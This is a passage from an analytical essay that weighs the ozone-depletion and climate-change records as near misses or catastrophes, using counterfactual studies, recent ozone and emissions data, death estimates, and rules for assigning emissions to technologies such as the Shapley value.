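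Young and colleagues estimated that without the CFC ban, plants and soils would have held 325 to 690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of this century. This would have left an extra 115 to 235 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, compared with a total of about 280 before the Industrial Revolution. They estimated that the extra carbon dioxide would have caused 0.5 to 1.0°C of additional warming. The greenhouse effect of the CFCs themselves would have added more. Lancaster University's *Scientists reveal how landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance* puts the combined warming at 2.5°C, on top of the warming from other causes.

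The second study extends the first but is not an independent check on it, because Newman and Oman worked on both and both rely on the same growth rate.

### Whether the avoided world was a catastrophe

Paul Young described such a world as "catastrophic for human health, but also for vegetation" in a statement published by the University of Exeter (2021). He was not applying a numerical threshold. Neither model calculates deaths or harvests, so their results cannot show whether that world would meet any of the criteria for catastrophe.

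Steinhardt's threshold requires about 8 million deaths a year. Skin cancer now kills somewhat more than 100,000 people a year worldwide, so deaths would have to rise more than sixtyfold. If they rose in proportion to DNA-damaging UV light, to 7.5 times the present number, there would still be fewer than a million a year. Skin cancer can increase faster than the UV dose, but it usually takes decades to develop, and people can cover up or stay indoors at midday.

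Food loss is the more likely route to a catastrophe. People cannot shield fields from ultraviolet light as they can their own skin, and damage to crops, forests and plankton would have occurred everywhere at once, in a climate 2.5°C warmer than it would otherwise have been. A long failure of harvests could meet Steinhardt's threshold, and perhaps Bostrom's higher one. But the studies only make this conceivable. Young and colleagues modelled how much carbon plants would store, not how much grain farmers would harvest, and farmers can change crops or breed hardier ones. Extinction would require far more damage, and nothing in either simulation points to it.

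The simulations' assumption about human behaviour is harder to accept than their chemistry. Both assume that people would keep making more CFCs every year for generations while the ozone disappeared. By 2040 everyone on Earth would have been living under an ozone layer as thin as the edge of today's Antarctic hole, and production would still have been growing. Advanced Science News' *Landmark CFC ban gave planet fighting chance against global warming* reports that Young himself hoped the world "never would have reached" the one he simulated.

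A near miss is a case that would have ended in catastrophe under conditions that could easily have held. The simulations assume seventy years of complete inaction, which was unlikely. A delay of ten or twenty years could easily have happened, since governments often take that long, but it would have caused much less damage than the simulations show. The treaty prevented very great harm, but the models do not show that one failed negotiation would have led to catastrophe.

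### The bromine counterfactual

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*, Crutzen (1995) considered what would have happened if the chemical industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs. He thought the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. Before 1974, nobody had considered what chlorine or bromine might do to the ozone layer, and he concluded that humanity had been extremely lucky.

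The main weakness of the world-avoided models is that they assume people would ignore a disaster for decades. This scenario avoids that weakness because the disaster arrives before people understand it.

The chemistry supports him. Bromine drives the same kind of cycle as chlorine, but it spends far more of its time in an active form. Chlorine atoms readily take hydrogen from methane and turn into hydrogen chloride, a stable reservoir. Bromine atoms hardly react with methane at all, and sunlight quickly breaks up bromine nitrate, the counterpart of chlorine nitrate. Bromine is therefore much less dependent on polar clouds to release it, so it can destroy ozone at any latitude. Bromine monoxide also reacts with chlorine monoxide in a cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms:

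- Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂
- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- BrO + ClO → Br + Cl + O₂
- Net result: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

Scientists commonly treat a bromine atom in the stratosphere as about sixty times as destructive to ozone as a chlorine atom. Some of that effect comes from bromine monoxide reacting with chlorine monoxide, so bromine would have been less destructive if CFCs had never been made. It would still have been very destructive, because two molecules of bromine monoxide can also react with each other.

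It is less clear that industry might have chosen bromine. Chlorine was cheaper because manufacturers make it from common salt, and seawater contains nearly 300 times as much chlorine as bromine by weight. Bromine atoms are also more than twice as heavy as chlorine atoms, which raises a compound's boiling point. The CFC in most household refrigerators boils at about −30°C. With both its chlorine atoms replaced by bromine, it would boil at around room temperature and make a poor household refrigerant. Sunlight also breaks carbon-bromine bonds more easily than carbon-chlorine bonds, so much of the bromine compound would break down before it reached the stratosphere.

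These obstacles could be overcome. Suppliers of leaded petrol needed bromine for the compounds that cleared lead out of engines, and by the 1930s a plant was extracting it from seawater on an industrial scale. Industry also chose bromine where it had an advantage. Halons, bromine-containing relatives of CFCs, put out fires very well, and some are stable enough to reach the stratosphere. Manufacturers sold them for fire extinguishers, but in much smaller quantities than CFCs.

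A complete switch to bromine was therefore unlikely, but a partial switch would also have been dangerous. If each bromine atom destroys sixty times as much ozone as a chlorine atom, replacing one chlorine atom in sixty with bromine would have roughly doubled the gases' ozone-destroying power, provided that the bromine reached the same height. A cheaper source of bromine, or a popular spray that used a halon, might have been enough to cause this. Price and boiling point prevented it, rather than any effort to protect the ozone layer, so to that extent Crutzen was right to call it luck.

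He also imagined that chlorine itself might have behaved more like bromine, in which case the same industrial choices would have had a far worse result. This is a different kind of luck, since chlorine's properties could not have varied in the way a company's decision could. It still matters when using the record to judge how careful people are with new chemicals. For more than forty years after CFCs came into use, their makers did not know how chlorine would behave in the stratosphere, so they would have been no more cautious if it had been more destructive.

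It is uncertain whether a bromine disaster would have been severe enough to count as a catastrophe, just as it is for the simulated 2060s. Scientists were already measuring ozone over Antarctica in 1956, so they would have detected a worldwide fall even if they could not explain it. Finding the cause might have taken years, and the longer-lived compounds would have gone on destroying ozone for decades after a ban. The bromine case is a better candidate for a near miss than the unregulated world of the models, but its probability and death toll are matters of judgement.

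### The ozone layer now

The ozone layer is slowly recovering, although the last two Antarctic holes seem at first to point in opposite directions. NOAA and NASA measured both:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average area, 7 September to 13 October | 18.7 million km² | 25 million km² |
| Largest area on one day | 22.9 million km² | 27.1 million km² |
| Rank | Fifth smallest since 1992 | Seventh largest in 48 years |
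| Extra area if chemical levels were still as high as around 2000 | Over 2.6 million km² | About 3.5 million km² |

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) measured a peak ozone shortfall of 36.7 million tonnes in 2025, more than a quarter below the average for 1990 to 2010.

Weather explains most of the difference between the two years. Large waves in the atmosphere usually disturb the polar vortex, but they were unusually weak in August and September 2026, according to NOAA. The vortex therefore grew larger and kept more air cold enough for the cloud reactions. The 2026 hole was wide but not exceptionally deep. Down To Earth's *Ozone hole reaches notable threshold early again* (2026) reports that in mid-September the hole's area was about 5 million square kilometres above average for the season, while the total amount of missing ozone was close to average. The lowest reading at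 the South Pole was 105 Dobson units, equal to a layer of ozone about 1 millimetre thick.

The average area grew by 6.3 million square kilometres from one year to the next. That is more than the reduction NOAA attributes to 25 years of falling chemical levels, so the size of the hole in a single year cannot show whether the ozone layer is recovering. A better test is whether ozone is returning at the heights and in the months where falling CFC levels should make the most difference. Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues ran this test in *Fingerprinting the Recovery of Antarctic Ozone* (2025). They used models to work out the pattern that a decline in ozone-depleting substances should leave, then looked for it in satellite records. By 2018 the match was too close to explain by natural variation, at 95 per cent confidence.

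The ozone-depleting chemicals are disappearing slowly. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since its peak around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. Old building insulation and landfills still release CFCs made decades ago.

WMO and the UN Environment Programme publish a joint assessment of the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic if current policies stay in place. The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

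Recent estimates put recovery in the Antarctic somewhat later. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives the 2070s. According to new research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), the ozone layer's recovery could be delayed by up to a decade by space debris and rising emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products.

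## Carbon dioxide: the damage so far and the worst cases

Manufacturers could replace the CFCs in refrigerators with other chemicals. Carbon dioxide is harder to avoid because coal, oil and gas release heat when their carbon combines with oxygen, and that reaction produces carbon dioxide. Ozone-depleting chemicals are declining, but carbon dioxide is still building up. It will reach 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54 per cent above its pre-industrial level, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026).

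### How carbon dioxide warms the planet

Sunlight warms the land and sea, which give off the energy as infrared radiation. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up nearly all of the air, let infrared through, but carbon dioxide absorbs some of it and radiates it in all directions, including back down. At the wavelengths that carbon dioxide absorbs, the radiation that escapes to space comes from high in the atmosphere, where the air is cold. Adding carbon dioxide means that this radiation escapes from even higher, where the air is colder and radiates less. The planet then loses less energy than it receives and warms until the two balance again. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, another greenhouse gas, which adds to the warming.

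The planet is now far from that balance. The gap between the energy it receives and the energy it loses has more than doubled since 1976–1995, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026).

Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already absorbs most of the infrared at its strongest wavelengths. This alone would make each new tonne emitted cause less warming. But as total emissions grow, the oceans and plants remove a smaller share of each new tonne, and the deep ocean becomes less effective at drawing heat away from the surface. These effects roughly cancel, so warming rises almost linearly with the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted.

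The slope of that line comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its Sixth Assessment gives a best estimate of 1.65°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, with a likely range of 1.0 to 2.3°C. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.66 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. *2025 Global Carbon Budget* (2025), a blog post that quotes the IPCC's figures, also plots measured temperatures against total emissions and finds a slope of 1.77°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. A slightly steeper slope is to be expected because measured temperatures also include the effects of other gases.

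The slope makes it possible to turn emissions into degrees. The IPCC counted about 2,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 1850 to 2019. People have since emitted roughly 42 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 250 billion tonnes up to the end of 2025:

- 2,650 billion tonnes × 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes ≈ 1.2°C

The IPCC's range for the slope gives warming of between 0.7 and 1.7°C. Forster and colleagues estimate all human-caused warming in 2025 at 1.37°C, a little above the central result. Methane and other greenhouse gases add to the warming from carbon dioxide, while particles from smokestacks and exhausts offset part of it by reflecting sunlight. These particles are also deadly to breathe, and as countries clean their air, they lose some of this cooling. Forster and colleagues give this as one reason for the current high rate of warming.

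### Warming now and by 2100

Human-caused warming is increasing by about 0.27°C a decade, though a single year's temperature can differ from that trend. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* puts the measured temperature at 1.5°C above the pre-industrial level in 2024, when the Pacific weather pattern El Niño added heat, and 1.39°C above it in 2025. At current emissions, human-caused warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030, according to the University of Leeds' *The Earth is accumulating heat at an accelerating rate*.

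The Global Carbon Project expects fossil fuels to release 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026, 0.4 per cent less than in 2025. It attributes the fall to solar and wind power and to an oil shock from the conflict in Iran. Deforestation and other changes in land use bring the total to 43.3 billion tonnes, slightly more than in 2025. Total emissions have grown by 0.3 per cent a year over the past decade, down from 1.7 per cent a year in the decade before.

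Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted so far, so it continues even if annual emissions stay level. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, people can emit another 150 billion tonnes, which is less than four years of emissions at the current rate. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, gives 1,035 billion tonnes for 2°C, or 24 years of emissions. The extra half a degree allows 885 billion tonnes. The IPCC's estimate of warming per tonne would allow about 1,100 billion if carbon dioxide caused all of that half a degree, but other gases will cause some of it.

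The UN Environment Programme compares governments' plans with these limits every year. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) gives the latest results:

| What governments do | Warming above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.8°C by 2100, and still rising |
| Carry out their pledges, then make similar efforts | 2.6°C by 2100 |
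| Also meet their net-zero targets | 2.1°C by 2100 |
| Cut emissions by 45 per cent by 2035 and keep cutting | Peak of 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, with about a 50 per cent chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100 |

The UN report's outlook is worse than in the previous year's edition. A co-author attributed this to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. The figures are also uncertain because it is uncertain how strongly the climate responds to emissions. At the top of the IPCC's range, each future tonne of carbon dioxide would cause 40 per cent more warming than under the best estimate.

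### Deaths from heat

Death certificates seldom list heat as a cause, so researchers estimate heat deaths statistically. Qi Zhao, Yuming Guo and colleagues (2021) compared daily deaths with daily temperatures in 750 places in 43 countries. For each place they found the temperature at which the fewest people died, then counted the extra deaths on hotter and colder days. Extending this method to the whole world, they estimated about 489,000 heat deaths a year between 2000 and 2019. The Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, estimated an average of 546,000 a year for 2012 to 2021.

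Many of these people would have died of heat even in a stable climate. To isolate the effect of warming, Ana Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) ran the same kind of calculation twice for 732 places, using simulated temperatures with and without human emissions. They attributed 37 per cent of heat deaths in the warm season to human-caused warming. Applying that share to the worldwide totals gives 180,000 to 200,000 deaths a year, a rough figure because the study had little data from Africa and South Asia.

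Warming also prevents some deaths from cold. Zhao and colleagues estimated that cold causes 4.6 million deaths a year, over nine times as many as heat. Between the early 2000s and the late 2010s, the share of all deaths linked to cold fell by 0.51 percentage points, while the share linked to heat rose by 0.21 points. Warming may therefore have prevented more temperature-related deaths than it has caused so far, although better housing and medical care probably explain part of the fall in cold deaths. The benefit will shrink as the planet heats up, and it is small in countries that were already hot.

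Climate change also kills in ways other than through temperature. The World Health Organization has projected about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050 from malnutrition, malaria, diarrhoea and heat stress combined. That projection excludes deaths from floods, storms and wars.

### Deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution

Burning fossil fuels would kill people even if carbon dioxide had no effect on the climate. Smokestacks and exhausts release fine particles, and gases that form more particles in the air. The smallest, less than 2.5 thousandths of a millimetre across, travel deep into the lungs and contribute to heart disease, strokes and lung disease.

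Researchers estimate these deaths in three steps. They use a model of the atmosphere to work out how many of the particles in each place come from fossil fuels. They then take from long-term health studies how much a given concentration raises the risk of death, and apply that increase to the number of people who die there each year. The results differ widely:

- Erin McDuffie and colleagues (2021) estimated 1.05 million deaths in 2017.
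- The Lancet Countdown estimated 2.52 million in 2022.
- Jos Lelieveld and colleagues (2023) estimated 5.13 million a year, with a range of 3.63 to 6.32 million. They included ozone near the ground, which harms the lungs.
- Karn Vohra and colleagues (2021) estimated 8.7 million in 2018.

The estimates differ partly because researchers disagree over how deadly the particles are. McDuffie and colleagues attributed 3.83 million deaths to fine particles from all sources, while Lelieveld and colleagues attributed 8.34 million to outdoor air pollution as a whole. The two teams also differ on fossil fuels' share of those deaths, which works out at 27 per cent for McDuffie's team and 61 per cent for Lelieveld's. Vohra and colleagues used a steeper relationship between particles and deaths than most other researchers, and estimated a toll of 10.2 million for 2012, with a confidence interval from below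 zero to 17 million.

Even the lowest of the four estimates is about five times the number of heat deaths that warming causes, so air pollution has probably been deadlier than warming so far. Unlike warming, air pollution falls quickly once people stop burning the fuel or filter the smoke, because rain washes the particles out of the air within days or weeks.

### The dispute over the worst cases

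Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had neglected the worst outcomes of climate change. They called for study of warming of 3°C or more by 2100, and of how it might lead to mass deaths or even extinction. They also warned that a failed harvest could raise food prices, bring down a government and start a war, and that a society weakened by one of these would cope worse with the next. How much warming would be disastrous therefore depends partly on how fragile societies are. In one projection they cited, about two billion people would live in places with an average yearly temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with about 30 million today, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast.

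Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie (2022) answered in *Catastrophic Climate Risks Should Be Neither Understated nor Overstated*. They objected to the emissions scenarios behind such projections, which assume much more fossil fuel use than now seems likely. In separate work, they had found 2 to 3°C of warming by 2100 in the scenarios that best matched recent trends. Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic climate risks were plausible and still neglected.

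The projection of 2.8°C under current policies narrowly supports Burgess and his co-authors on emissions. It does not settle how strongly the climate will respond, or whether societies would hold together at 3°C. No historical case is similar enough to show whether they would, and existing economic models do not represent wars or the collapse of governments well.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that climate change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, within a century. He gave AI a 1 in 10 chance. John Halstead, in *Climate Change and Longtermism* (2022), built several models of direct extinction from warming and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000. His best guess for indirect routes, such as war between great powers, was also about 1 in 100,000, and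 he found it hard to justify more than 1 in 1,000. Both men's estimates are personal judgements about events with no precedent. Ord's is about a hundred times Halstead's best guess, at the upper limit of what Halstead considered defensible.

Much of the remaining concern involves tipping points, levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. Known tipping points can make climate change much worse without making the planet uninhabitable. David Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2022) reviewed the evidence for 16 of them and put the most likely threshold for the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets at about 1.5°C, though their estimates for both range up to 3°C. The ice would take centuries to millennia to melt. Crossing most of these thresholds would change the global temperature by a few tenths of a degree, so the main damage would come from higher seas,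 dead coral reefs and shifts in rainfall.

A moist greenhouse would make Earth nearly uninhabitable. In computer simulations of planets covered by water, the climate has a second stable state with an average temperature of about 57°C, compared with 15°C on Earth today. Alexey Turchin and two anonymous co-authors report that Ord's estimate rests mainly on this possibility. They argue that people underestimate it because of survival bias, since nobody would be alive to study the climate on a planet that had already tipped into this state. That Earth has had no such disaster is therefore weak evidence that they are rare, and a fairly small push might be enough to cause one.

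Earth's past warm periods are evidence of where the tipping threshold lies, even though survival bias can hide how often planets cross it. About 50 million years ago, Earth was more than 10°C warmer than before the Industrial Revolution and did not tip, so the threshold must have been higher than that, at least under the conditions of the time. Turchin and his co-authors point out that today's warming is unusually fast, and the sun is also slightly brighter than it was 50 million years ago. These differences leave some doubt, but they are weak grounds for expecting the threshold to be near 3°C.

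### If the climate reacted more strongly

In his thought experiment of "worse global warming", Bostrom imagines a rise of 15 or 20°C instead of the expected 3°C. He adds that the problem could also have been worse if fossil fuels had been more plentiful and cheaper to extract, if clean energy had been more expensive, or if greenhouse gases had built up for decades with little visible effect before temperatures shot up. For warming to threaten civilization itself, he thinks it may also be necessary to assume that people could not cool the planet artificially, for instance by reflecting sunlight.

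If the straight-line relationship also held in Bostrom's world, a rise of 15°C instead of 3°C would make the slope five times as steep, or 2.25°C per 1,000 billion tonnes. By the end of 1989 people had emitted about 1,400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which in the real world caused roughly 0.6°C of warming. In Bostrom's world the same emissions would have caused more than 3°C, so people in 1990 would already have lived with more warming than current policies imply for 2100.

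A stronger reaction would have been more dangerous, but people would also have noticed it much sooner. With that warning, and with nuclear power available from the 1950s as a partial substitute for coal, governments might have acted in time to avoid the full 15°C, though not to avoid serious damage. Bostrom's version with a delay is more dangerous because it removes the early warning, much as the bromine scenario does for the ozone layer.

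How lucky humanity was depends on whether luck is judged by the physics or by what people knew at the time. Physics determines how strongly the climate reacts to carbon dioxide, so the reaction could not easily have been different, and evidence from past climates and measured warming rules out one five times as strong. But the people who built economies on coal and oil did not know how strong it was, despite some early warnings, and for decades they would have burned just as much if it had been far stronger. The makers of CFCs were in the same position.

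Clean energy was less certain to become cheap. Solar panels did so after governments subsidised them for years and manufacturers, mainly in China, learned to make them in huge numbers. Different policies could have delayed that by decades. In 2019, Bostrom described forecasts of 3 to 4.5°C above the temperature in 2000 as typical for a world that took no significant action. The current-policy projection of 2.8°C is lower, even though it is measured from the cooler pre-industrial climate. A world without cheap solar power would probably be on course for considerably more warming than this one, but far less than 15°C.

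### How climate change compares with the thresholds

Global warming cannot count as a near miss yet, because it has not ended. It could become one if temperatures peak and it becomes clear that slightly higher emissions, or a slightly stronger climate response to them, would have led to disaster.

"Catastrophe under way" is already a fair description of some places. A UN report warns that on small island states "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. But these states are home to less than 1 per cent of humanity, and most of their people do not live on the lowest islands. Worldwide, the roughly 200,000 heat deaths a year from warming would have to increase fortyfold to meet Steinhardt's 1 per cent threshold. They are much further below Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent, and most economists expect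 3°C of warming to cost much less than his alternative threshold of half of world output. Climate change is so far a serious harm below both thresholds, and nobody can estimate well how likely it is to become a catastrophe.

Air pollution comes closer to Steinhardt's threshold. The table extends each yearly estimate over ten years, as for lead:

| Estimate of deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution | Deaths in ten years | Share of humanity |
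|---|---|---|
| McDuffie and colleagues | 10.5 million | 0.13% |
| Lancet Countdown | 25 million | 0.32% |
| Lelieveld and colleagues | 51 million | 0.64% |
| Vohra and colleagues | 87 million | 1.09% |

By the highest of the four estimates, fossil fuels kill 80 million people in just over nine years, which would make their smoke a catastrophe by Steinhardt's strict definition. But the uncertainty around that estimate is wide and the other three fall well short, so it is possible but unproven that the smoke meets this definition. All four totals are large enough for his looser list of disasters.

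## Which technology caused climate change: steam power, combustion engines or electrification

A forecaster who wants a base rate for harmful technologies has to decide which ones to count as causes of climate change. Global warming could count once, against steam power, or three times, against steam power, combustion engines and electrification. It could also count against none of them, if the fuel is to blame instead. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar list only about two dozen general-purpose technologies, so a difference of three entries matters to the estimate.

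### Where the carbon dioxide came from

Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026) gives emissions by fuel for every year from 1850 to 2024. The table adds up these emissions and converts them from carbon to carbon dioxide. The figure for land use, mainly forest clearing, comes from the total that *2025 Global Carbon Budget* quotes.

| Source | Cumulative carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) | Share |
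|---|---|---|
| Coal | 845 | 31% |
| Oil | 638 | 23% |
| Natural gas | 277 | 10% |
| Cement | 50 | 2% |
| Gas flaring and other industrial sources | 35 | 1% |
| Land use | 909 | 33% |
| Total | 2,754 | 100% |

Starting the count in 1850 makes little difference to the fossil-fuel figures, because even a hundred earlier years at the 1850 rate would add only about 1 per cent. Columbia University's *Contributions to Global Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions*, which goes back to 1751, gives almost the same proportions, with 46 per cent of fossil emissions from coal, 35 per cent from oil and 15 per cent from gas.

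The land-use figure is much less certain. The table uses 248 billion tonnes of carbon, while *Observations of greenhouse gases as climate indicators* cites an older estimate of 205 billion tonnes since 1750, give or take 60 billion. CSIRO's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025) notes that the 2025 edition revised land-use emissions upwards.

Land use also accounts for a smaller share of carbon dioxide emissions than it once did. In the first half of the twentieth century it released about as much carbon dioxide as fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions to set new record in 2025* (2025). The Global Carbon Project projects that it will release 5.1 billion tonnes in 2026, or 12 per cent of the total.

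Much of the cleared land became fields and pasture. Lipsey and his co-authors include the domestication of plants in their list of general-purpose technologies, so a forecaster who uses the whole list could count land-use emissions against farming. The other two-thirds of the carbon dioxide came almost entirely from burning fossil fuels.

### The machines that burned the fuel

Early steam engines pumped water out of mines. Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 wasted nearly all the heat in its coal, so it paid mainly at collieries, where coal was almost free. James Watt and others made the engine efficient enough to drive mills, and later engineers put it on rails and in ships. But steam engines were only one of the major uses of coal. DataHub's *270 years of burning the story behind global co2 data* also mentions iron foundries and city heating.

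The classic age of steam accounts for little of the warming. Fossil emissions from 1850 to 1899 make up about 2 per cent of the total up to 2024. Coal burned for all purposes from 1850 to 1949 accounts for about a tenth of that total.

Charles Parsons built a practical steam turbine in 1884. In a turbine, steam pushes against blades on a spinning shaft instead of driving a piston back and forth, which suits an electric generator. Power stations adopted turbines in the early twentieth century, and coal-fired stations still use them. Piston steam engines disappeared from most factories, ships and railways, but the use of steam power grew. More than three-quarters of all coal emissions date from 1950 or later, and coal emissions in 2024 were the highest in the series, about 80 times the 1850 level.

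Petrol and diesel engines burn fuel inside the cylinder rather than under a boiler. As cars, lorries and diesel ships spread after the Second World War, emissions from oil climbed steeply. They overtook emissions from coal in 1968 and stayed higher until 2004.

Gas turbines came into wide use last. They burn fuel in compressed air, and the hot gas spins the blades directly. They power jet aircraft and, since the late twentieth century, many gas-fired power stations. They count as combustion engines here because the fuel burns inside the machine.

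### Three rules for assigning the emissions

Responsibility for the same emissions can shift depending on the rules used to assign them, as researchers have found when comparing countries. Carbon Brief's *How colonial rule radically shifts historical responsibility for climate change* reassigned emissions from colonies to the countries that ruled them. This raised the EU and UK's combined share of historical warming by nearly a third, to 19 per cent, and reduced India's by 15 per cent.

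One way to divide emissions among technologies is to assign them to the machine that burns the fuel. Another is to assign them to the technology that delivers the final service, such as light or travel. The table applies both methods to today's fossil emissions, using rounded shares for each sector.

| Sector | Approximate share | By machine | By final use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power stations | 30% | Steam | Electrification |
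| Gas- and oil-fired power stations | 10% | Mostly combustion engines | Electrification |
| Transport | 22% | Combustion engines | Combustion engines |
| Industry, including cement | 25% | Mostly none of the three | None of the three |
| Heating and cooking in buildings | 8% | None of the three | None of the three |
| Fuel production and other uses | 5% | Mixed | Mixed |

If emissions are assigned to the type of machine that burns the fuel, steam and combustion engines are each responsible for roughly 30 per cent, and electrification for none, because wires, motors and lamps burn no fuel. If they are assigned by final use, electrification is responsible for 40 per cent and combustion engines for 22 per cent. Steam's share is then almost zero, since hardly anyone now uses a steam engine directly. Under either rule, about a third of emissions belong to none of the three technologies. These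 come from furnaces, kilns and boilers, and from making cement, which releases carbon dioxide when limestone turns into lime.

The result of the final-use rule depends on how far one traces the use of energy. Industry uses about two-fifths of the world's electricity, and its customers want steel and clothes rather than electric motors. Tracing use all the way would assign emissions to housing, food and travel, which are human needs rather than technologies. Stopping at the technology that delivers the service is a reasonable choice for a tally of technologies, though other stopping points are possible.

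The third rule assigns each technology the emissions that would not have happened without it. This is closest to the ordinary meaning of "cause", but it requires guessing what would have happened instead. Without electricity, people would have burned more coal and gas in factory engines and street lamps, so electrification's share would probably be below 40 per cent. Without combustion engines, travellers would have relied more on steam trains, and perhaps on electric cars, which competed with petrol cars around 1900. Without steam, deep coal mines would have flooded and coal-fired power stations would not have existed. Nobody can calculate these effects exactly, but each technology probably added a great deal to emissions.

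The rules give different answers for a coal-fired power station. Suppose one emits 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Counting by machine assigns all of it to steam power, because a steam turbine drives the generator, while counting by final use assigns all of it to electrification. The third rule assigns the full amount to each technology, because the station would be useless without the turbine or without the grid. The total is then 10 million tonnes, twice what the station emits.

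The third rule can instead undercount emissions when one technology can replace another. If steam and diesel engines could do the same work with the same emissions, removing either one would leave total emissions unchanged. Under the rule, neither would be responsible for any of the carbon dioxide, even though one of them had emitted it.

### Dividing shared emissions with the Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician and economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result among its contributors. Each contributor's share is the amount it adds when the contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The shares always add up to the total, so nothing is counted twice.

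The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that steam, the electricity grid and combustion engines together cause 100 units of emissions:

- Steam alone causes 20 units, from mills and railways.
- The grid alone causes none, because it runs on hydropower.
- Steam and the grid together cause 60 units: the original 20, and 40 from coal-fired power stations.
- Combustion engines add 40 units, whatever else exists.

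Three technologies can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Steam adds | Grid adds | Combustion engines add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, grid, engines | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Steam, engines, grid | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Grid, steam, engines | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Grid, engines, steam | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Engines, steam, grid | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Engines, grid, steam | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| **Average** | **40** | **20** | **40** |

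The calculation splits the 40 units from power stations equally between steam and the grid. The third rule would have given steam 60 units, the grid 40 and engines 40, for a total of 140. Steam came before the grid, so assigning each technology only what it added at the time would give steam 20 units and the grid 40, the reverse of their Shapley shares. The Shapley calculation averages over the possible orders of arrival, so it does not assign a technology extra units for arriving late.

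The result still depends on which technologies could have replaced others. Suppose combustion engines could have driven the generators as well as steam did, so the grid caused the same 40 extra units with either. The grid is now essential to those emissions, while steam and engines are interchangeable. The grid adds the 40 units in four of the six orders, and steam and engines add them in one each. The new averages are about 27 for steam, 27 for the grid and 47 for engines. The Shapley value prevents double counting, but it still relies on guesses about how history could have gone differently.

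### Whether the fuel is to blame

One objection to every division so far is that the carbon dioxide comes from fossil fuel, and the machines can run without that fuel. A steam turbine runs equally well on heat from a nuclear reactor, some cars burn ethanol made from sugar cane, and Norway has produced nearly all its electricity from hydropower for generations.

Recent figures support the objection. CSIRO reports that 40 economies cut their fossil emissions significantly between 2016 and 2025 while still growing. Together they produce 26 per cent of today's fossil carbon dioxide. Growth in solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). That is not yet enough to lower global emissions lastingly, but it shows that an economy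 can use more electricity without burning more coal.

Cheap fossil energy made these technologies general-purpose. *Climate Change and the Sea* lists steam power, automobiles, assembly lines and computers among the things people have run on coal, oil and gas. A steam engine can burn wood, but forests could not have supplied Victorian Britain's mills and railways for long. A kilogram of petrol holds several hundred times as much energy as a kilogram of the lead-acid batteries in early electric cars. Even though the engine wasted most of that energy, a petrol car could go much further than an electric one and refuel in minutes.

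The argument for counting a fuel's harm against the machine that burns it is convincing for steam and combustion engines. These engines belong in the safety record because they spread through whole economies, which coal and oil made possible. Anyone who credits the engines with the benefits should also count the harm from their fuel, as with leaded petrol.

Of the three technologies, electrification has the weakest case for an entry in the safety record, because electricity can be generated without fossil fuels. Coal helped many countries build their grids quickly, and DataHub links the sharp rise in emissions around 1900 partly to the spread of electricity. But places with rivers suited to hydropower electrified without much coal, and a lamp works the same whatever turns the generator. If solar panels had been cheap in 1900, electricity might have become just as widely used with far less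 carbon dioxide.

A forecaster could also list fossil energy as a single technology and leave the machines out. This avoids dividing the emissions, but it departs from the lists economists usually make, which include steam engines and electricity rather than the fuels they run on.

### How many entries each rule gives

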